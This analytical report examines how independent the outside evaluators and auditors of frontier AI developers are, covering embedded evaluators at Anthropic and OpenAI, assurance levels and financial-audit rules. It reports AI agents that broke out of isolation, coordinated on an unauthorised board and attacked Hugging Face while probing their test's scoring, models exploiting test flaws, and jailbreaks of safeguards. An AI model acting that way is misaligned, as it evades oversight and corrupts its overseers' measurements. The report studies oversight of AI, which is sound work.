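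Neither arrangement removed the tester's commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic remained rivals, and Irregular still depended on its customers for income. Amazon would likewise still have been an investor and distributor if it had followed a published protocol. A protocol would mainly have made it easier to check whether those interests had affected the results. If OpenAI had taken a Claude jailbreak from the 2025 exercise to the US government, officials would have had good reason to suspect its motives. But they could have asked for the 60 questions, run them on all six models and found out within days whether Claude was unusually weak.

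## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer and see much of what its own staff see. Amazon had many ties to the developer it reported on, and Irregular depended on its customers for income. An embedded evaluator can avoid such ties and can examine training records, internal tests and incident logs that no outside tester could reach. But working inside a developer does not make an assessor independent of it. Of the evaluators Anthropic chose, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, comes close to being a third party, but the consultancy Accenture does not.

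### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same day to follow. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and a former chief AI officer of the NSA. The signatories set five conditions for a credible evaluation:

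- No frontier developer may own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its pay depend on what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses and mitigates its conflicts of interest.
- Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them make public where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The developer has a limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
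- The developer may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and their funding must be secure enough to survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators get the access of a senior employee who does the same kind of risk assessment, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They can also talk to staff one on one.

Amazon would fail the first condition because of its cloud and sales agreements with Anthropic. It is less clear whether its shares in Anthropic would also breach the condition. The signatories rule out an evaluator owned by the developer, but they do not expressly rule out one that owns part of the developer. The duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts presumably covers shares, although an evaluator might argue that disclosing them was enough.

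Some signatories work for organisations that hope to do this work, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce. They signed in a personal capacity, but their employers would benefit from better access, and the ban on other business would exclude some large consultancies that might compete with them. The ban is still sensible because it resembles the much older ISO/IEC rules on inspection bodies.

The Forum also publishes a standard set of terms, AEF-1, which METR, SecureBio and Transluce have started to use.

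### Anthropic's terms for METR and SecureBio

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. It defines independence as holding no equity in the company being evaluated and not depending on it financially or operationally. The equity rule closes the gap in the Forum's first condition and would exclude Amazon even if it had no other tie to Anthropic.

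Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. It admits that the parallel is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners.

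METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other developers could leak the architecture, but Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason, after an internal review. METR also keeps the team separate from its other staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees.

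Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms may be the result of hard bargaining. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, cites an earlier report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

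Only METR has these terms so far. Anthropic has set up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations, with the access Anthropic chooses to give | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but subject to redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

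SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. It gives new partners less access and narrower rights at first, to see whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

That is a reasonable way to build trust, but it limits what a first-tier report can show. If Anthropic has to approve publication, even an accurate favourable report may mislead readers, because they cannot know whether Anthropic blocked an unfavourable one.

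### The first report and its redactions

METR published its first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. METR assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, a speedup that comes partly from AI now doing some of the research. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

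METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

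A right to redact anything non-public is much wider than the narrow categories Anthropic described on October 15. METR started the work two months before the new terms came out, so an older agreement may have governed this report. If the new terms do apply, the "narrow" categories permit a lot of redaction. METR's next report should make this clearer.

These redactions make METR's independence more important. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis the way they could repeat a jailbreak, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement and honesty.

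Even so, METR found something that an outsider could hardly have discovered, because it read the private version of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it left out most of the uncertainty.

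### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator in September. Faculty, an AI firm that Accenture bought in 2026, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for the first phase of the evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

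Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic breaches the Forum's condition against other significant business. Payment alone would not breach it, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. A paid assessor can also be a third party under ISO/IEC's definitions. The joint group is a bigger problem than payment because Accenture presumably earns more when its clients adopt Claude, and a damaging safety report could put those clients off. Amazon, which distributes Claude, has the same kind of interest.

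It is less clear whether Accenture meets Anthropic's own criterion. Accenture is a large consultancy with many other clients, so it probably does not depend on Anthropic financially. But an assessor can have a lot of business to lose without depending on the company it assesses. Anthropic's test of dependence may miss this case, which the Forum's test of "significant" business covers.

Anthropic accepts that the funding is unsatisfactory and thinks that the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

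Accenture's independence matters especially for jailbreaks because its planned work includes red-teaming and tests of safeguards. That work is closer to what Amazon's researchers did than Anthropic's other embedded evaluations are. METR's first report was about the pace of research, and SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of a risk report. If someone reported another jailbreak like the one in June, Accenture might therefore be the embedded team best placed to repeat it, and also the one with the strongest commercial reason to call it minor.

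### Who pays METR

METR says it receives no funding from the large AI laboratories, according to Clubic, though it gets free access to their models. For the assessment published in November, it took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, the units in which developers charge for AI use, mostly to analyse data. Because these tokens are worth money, an evaluator that relies on them could be more reluctant to offend the supplier. METR's tie to Anthropic is still far weaker than Accenture's, because METR does not earn more if Claude sells well.

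David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, and other critics argue that METR is not really independent of Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. Their argument concerns shared beliefs rather than money. People who already think advanced AI is very dangerous may look harder for some risks than for others, and may trust a company that shares their fears. However, METR also publicly suggested that Anthropic's statement on research speed could have been more informative, which a loyal ally would be unlikely to do.

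METR's denial, as reported, concerns funding from the laboratories themselves and leaves open whether individual donors hold shares in a developer or work for one. Because METR solicits donations, a full answer to its critics would also cover its donors' interests.

Editorial control has also varied between projects. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, and METR approved the final text. Tom's Guide reports that METR disclosed this arrangement. A developer that can suggest changes has less power than one with a veto, but readers still see only the text that both sides accepted.

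### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

METR worked inside OpenAI before either company announced an embedding programme. After OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, examine its internal records. METR says it takes no money from the large laboratories, which would apply to this inquiry too.

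The team had only two days on site at first. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

In its report, published on August 26, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

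The team could not have read all this material themselves. Three people reading for six eight-hour days would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote on X that the agents' output often missed key details, or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents working together are doing.

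Because of these limits, the explanation for the attack is probably less reliable than the estimate of its scale. A computer can count messages reliably, and people can check a sample. Motive is harder to establish because someone has to interpret what the agents wrote, and a misleading summary from an AI tool could affect the whole conclusion.

Time was the other constraint. Three people had six days, which is at most 18 working days between them, whereas METR's later assessment at Anthropic took about 137.

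### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. The firings matter for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies because these evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them.

OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which cites that report, OpenAI accused them of passing material to an outside safety organisation, among other things. The Wall Street Journal did not connect the dismissals to the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends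 firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything the three had described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

The researchers call these reasons a pretext. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

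Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three dismissed researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also feared the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from speaking openly.

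The public evidence does not show which side is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled or who received it, so outsiders can't test its claim. The researchers can describe what OpenAI told them but can't prove what its managers were thinking. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, as one would expect given OpenAI's track record. Their reaction is better evidence of the company's reputation than of why it dismissed the researchers.

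Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to inform outsiders has to decide every day what to pass on, and may break a rule in a way that a manager would otherwise have overlooked. Clear written rules about what staff can share would protect both the employee and the company.

The Forum's letter does not address this problem. Its signatories want to protect evaluators from retaliation and let them talk privately with staff, but they do not ask for protection for the staff. An employee who expects to lose their job for being candid will tell an evaluator very little, however much access the evaluator has under the contract.

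### OpenAI's agreements of November 16

OpenAI has invited outside testers to examine early versions of its models since GPT-4. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles for such work in September, which include giving a company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, announces agreements with four organisations. The assessments cover how OpenAI trains, tests and monitors its models, including those it uses only internally.

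| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training, to find and correct faults | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | One run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
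| Transluce | Review how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |

According to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring.

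Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, including of the evidence behind a conclusion.

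Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish facts that only OpenAI's staff know.

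Transluce gives the most detail about its contract, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. From early December, its staff are due to have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and to the models' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

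Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That partly makes up for the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The committee will learn of any serious problem Transluce finds in such a model, but the public won't unless OpenAI or the committee discloses it.

Goodfire's position is the least like an independent assessor's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that its role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, since its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign that Goodfire values its independence. But Goodfire would have failed the Forum's first condition outright if OpenAI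 had bought it, and an assessor whose client might buy it has a reason to stay on good terms with that client.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which he thinks involve credible partners and valuable investigations, but argues that they do not meet that promise. OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. To him this looks like a retreat, although he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

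The terms support him. Transluce, which had every reason to present its own pilot favourably, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones reports. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses.)

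Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in an NPR story, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. An employee with bad news is unlikely to come forward under that rule, especially after the October dismissals. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

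OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can request official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote on X that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

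The reply is a reasonable defence of starting small, since a company that has just dealt with several security incidents has good reason to limit who sees its systems. Its argument about standards is less convincing, because AEF-1 already existed and Transluce will use it to document the terms of this pilot. The lack of an agreed standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI has to approve the employees an assessor speaks to, when Anthropic encourages its staff to treat METR's team as colleagues.

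Anthropic gave METR much wider access than OpenAI has given anyone, but then removed most of the key evidence from METR's first report. The two companies therefore differ less in what the public gets to see than in the access they give evaluators.

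## What a formal audit of an AI developer requires

A formal audit examines the company that built a model, whereas Amazon's researchers tested one safeguard on one model. The most detailed proposal for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, five months before the Fable 5 suspension. Under its standards, neither Amazon nor Anthropic's own security team could lead an audit of Anthropic. Many specialist evaluators would also struggle to qualify, because developers often pay for the work and most experts have ties to developers.

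### The definition and its requirements

According to Brundage and colleagues, an auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation means measuring or analysing something, so a jailbreak test can be one piece of evidence in an audit.

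The audit covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or sabotage, and harm that grows out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence. The auditor looks at the developer's models, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues want this breadth because a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole, which they call an "abstraction error". They describe four ways this can happen:

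- The auditor examines the best-known model and misses a riskier one that the company uses internally.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe in combination.
- The public product is secure, but thieves could easily copy the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

The same error can make a company look worse than it is, if people judge all its defences by one jailbreak.

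To avoid such errors, auditors need non-public information, including training records, incident reports, meeting minutes and staff interviews. A developer can protect its secrets by lending auditors monitored computers or letting a few of them read sensitive material on site. If it refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against the developer, as auditors in other fields do.

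*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adds that auditors also need enough data and computing power to test thoroughly. For example, to be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in less than 1% of runs, an auditor needs about 300 independent runs without misbehaviour, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. A developer that opens all its files but provides little computing power can therefore still limit the auditor's conclusions.

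Auditors must also be independent and competent. Brundage and colleagues reject a company's internal audit department as insufficiently independent, even if it operates separately from the product teams. Few organisations have all the necessary expertise, so a lead auditor may hire specialists, for example in biological weapons, but is responsible for the whole audit.

The auditor sets the criteria in advance and records the evidence so that another auditor can repeat the work. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft, and the final record includes the developer's objections where appropriate. Brundage and colleagues also allow red-teaming without a fixed plan because it can uncover failures that nobody thought to put on a checklist, so a finding like Amazon's would be useful to an auditor.

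An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year, new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level when its assumptions no longer held. Under this rule, the classifier Anthropic trained in June would probably have required a new review.

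Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to examine the case for more auditing carefully, but it hardly affects the definitions.

### What an auditor can claim at each level

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

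| Level | Duration | What the auditor examines | Example of a claim | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, with its safety classifiers on and off; some internal documents; key staff | In three weeks, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
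| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | One or more systems, with partial access to their internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, including its weights; any process or decision; continuous monitoring data | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; collusion between several parties |
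| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tests for tampered hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms-control treaties and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

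The AAL-1 claim in the table is only that a search for weaknesses found none. An AAL-2 auditor can make a more useful claim about a release by checking whether the company followed its own procedure, which does not require finding every weakness in the model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Large developers could easily afford this, since $5 million a year is about 0.05% of the roughly $10 billion a year that Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon.

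Technology and staffing are harder problems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

### How far outside assessments fell short

Brundage and colleagues concluded that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing as they defined it did not yet exist. Yet they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. These claims seem to conflict because AAL-1 is a starting point, and some other industries would not call work at that level an audit.

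Most assessors had the same access to a model as any customer. Those with early access rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. Developers negotiated confidential contracts with assessors and sometimes didn't publicly name the assessors. Assessors mostly studied a model's capabilities at one point in time. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

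Developers sometimes made testing harder by updating a model during a test, which invalidated earlier results, or by switching to a weaker version without notice when their servers were overloaded. Brundage and colleagues based this account partly on their own experience because little evidence had been published.

The criticism of auditors' access is now partly out of date. METR's autumn 2026 assessment inside Anthropic resembles AAL-2, though it covered only the pace of research. Developers still take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms themselves.

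### What developers ask of outside assessors

Developers tend to describe outside assessment as support for their own work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three purposes:

- **Confirmation:** An assessor repeats the developer's tests or checks its methods and reasoning. If a model scored just below a danger threshold, for example, the assessor might run those tests again.
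- **Robustness:** An assessor uses different methods from the developer's, or attacks the safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** A specialist designs tests that the developer lacks the expertise or staff to produce.

Amazon's work most resembles a robustness test. A specialist who supplements the developer's own testing may count as a first party under ISO/IEC's definitions.

The Forum asks assessors for independent judgement, and for independent methods when they test robustness. It sets no conditions on shareholdings, fees or other business ties, so an investor's staff could qualify. It also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, while Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to convince outsiders. But the Forum's report describes its members' practices and explicitly excludes broader auditing, so it would be unfair to call it a weak audit standard.

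Boeing's experience makes the Forum's willingness to accept "sufficiently independent" internal assessors more worrying. The US aviation regulator let some Boeing employees act on its behalf when certifying aircraft. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress limited self-certification. An internal assessor at an AI developer could face similar pressure before a release.

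OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published 11 days before Fable 5 came out, is mainly about running and reporting tests. It asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's best performance, testing its safeguards or comparing it with other models. Each aim calls for a different "harness" (the prompts, tools and software around the model). To compare models, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount. UK AISI did this with GPT-5.5 by building a harness that automatically reused its jailbreak across many requests.

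Two of OpenAI's examples show how much scoring rules and token budgets can affect test results. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded cases where the model had exploited flaws in the test. In a separate hacking test, UK AISI gave models ten times as many tokens, and their performance improved by up to 59%.

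OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success, which is c/p if each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. For example, an attack that costs $2 per attempt and works once in 200 tries costs $400 per success, which many criminals could afford.

The playbook gives much less guidance on independence. OpenAI calls third-party evaluations independent but sets no conditions on who owns the evaluator, who pays it or who controls what it publishes.

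OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. OpenAI also reviews and approves their publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Excerpts from its contracts treat the assessor's own work as OpenAI's confidential information. Several assessors have published reports under this system, but the system would not meet the AI Evaluator Forum's later condition that the evaluator keep full editorial control.

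### Independence in financial auditing

Financial auditing has much stricter rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees public companies' financial reporting, requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance" in its rule *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. An auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially.

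In its Rule 2-01, SEC (2021) gives four questions to ask about any relationship between an auditor and a client:

- Does it give them a mutual or conflicting interest?
- Does it make the auditor check its own work?
- Does it make the auditor act as the client's manager or employee?
- Does it make the auditor an advocate for the client?

Amazon would probably fail three of these tests if it audited Anthropic. It invests in Anthropic and competes with it, promotes Claude to its own customers, and supplies computing hardware that a full audit would have to examine. A developer's own security team would fail because its members work for the developer.

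The SEC's strictest rule bars an auditor from having any direct financial interest in a client, or any material indirect one. A single share is enough to disqualify the auditor, and non-voting shares like Amazon's count too. The ban applies to the firm, its covered staff and their immediate families. An auditor can usually own a small part of a diversified fund that holds the client's shares. Someone who inherits shares in a client has at most 30 days to sell them once they know about them and are free to sell.

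An audit firm also generally loses its independence if a member of the audit team takes a senior financial reporting role at the client without waiting a year. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* warns that large overdue fees can be a problem too, because an auditor waiting to be paid may appear to have an interest in the client's success.

Most of these rules would also make sense for AI, but some are hard to apply. Many experts hold shares in AI companies, and former employees of a private company often cannot sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but allow other team members to hold shares if they disclose them. Their proposal is weaker than the SEC's rule. A specialist with shares could run a test on which the audit's conclusion depends, so a colleague without shares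 should repeat any such test.

Limits on income from one client are also hard to transfer from other fields, which often set a warning threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, each paying the same amount, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its fees, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be enough willing developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

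The case for separating audits from consulting is stronger. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning $25 million from auditing it and $27 million from consulting for it. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic raises a similar concern.

An auditor may also rely on the same AI models as the company it audits, a kind of dependence that the financial rules were not written for. For example, an auditor who owns no shares in Anthropic but uses Claude to read its records may still miss whatever Claude tends to miss. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an auditor on who controls it, whether it relies on the same AI models or tools as the company, and whether anyone can verify the evidence. The lowest grade determines the overall result.

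### Who should pay the auditor

The obvious objection to commissioned audits is that the company being audited pays the auditor. Financial auditing has never solved this problem. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), from a Texas accountants' association, calls this arrangement a "conflicted business model" and says that investors have suffered when auditors put their clients' interests first. A fixed fee helps, but the auditor may still hope for another contract or access to the next model.

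One option is for developers to pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. If frontier developers together earned $50 billion a year, a levy of just 0.01% would raise $5 million, enough for about five AAL-2 audits at the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimate. But auditors would still have a reason to please developers if each developer chose its own auditor.

An outside body could assign the auditors instead. This might have helped in June, when officials seem to have distrusted Katie Moussouris partly because Anthropic had chosen her. But that body may have its own interests. The US administration was in an open dispute with Anthropic at the time, so Anthropic would have had good reason to distrust an auditor chosen by the White House.

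Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to supervise the auditors, with several sources of funding and perhaps board members appointed by several governments. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US financial auditors. The PCAOB's standards can change, though. Corso (2026) reports in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* that in June the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls.

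Insurers could also fund audits. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a strong reason to want accurate audits. But some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and an insurer that does not cover a risk has little reason to pay for measuring it.

There is little evidence about how well these options work, so Brundage and colleagues do not choose between them. A common fund combined with outside assignment seems best in principle, since it removes the developer's control over the fee and the choice of auditor. The developer would still control access to its systems, so the auditor would also need a contractual or legal right of access.

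### The shortage of independent experts

A second objection is that too few people can do this work. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about third-party assessments in general. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. These numbers have probably grown since, but so has the amount of work to do. METR's assessment of a single question at Anthropic took more than half a year of one person's work.

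Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, accrediting auditors at several levels and pairing large professional firms with small specialist ones. They would let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. They also favour limited legal protection for auditors acting in good faith, because a small firm might otherwise refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of being sued.

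The shortage justifies some flexibility about who helps with an audit, but it is a poor reason to let a company like Amazon lead one. Amazon's researchers can still look for jailbreaks and report them, and an independent auditor can check their findings. The table compares such an informal finding with a formal audit that a developer commissions.

| | Informal finding by a partner firm | Formal audit on commission |
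|---|---|---|
| Scope | One weakness in one model | The company's models, hardware and decision-making, or a stated part of them |
| Criteria | Often none fixed in advance; perhaps a safeguard's stated purpose | Standards, laws and the company's own commitments, fixed in advance |
| Access | Usually a customer's or partner's access | Non-public records, systems and staff, depending on the assurance level |
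| Independence | The firm may be an investor, customer, supplier or rival | The lead auditor has no shares in the developer and does no consulting for it, but the developer may pay the fee |
| Reporting | The firm decides whom to tell and what to publish | A full report to the board and a public summary, with the scope, assurance level and reasoning |
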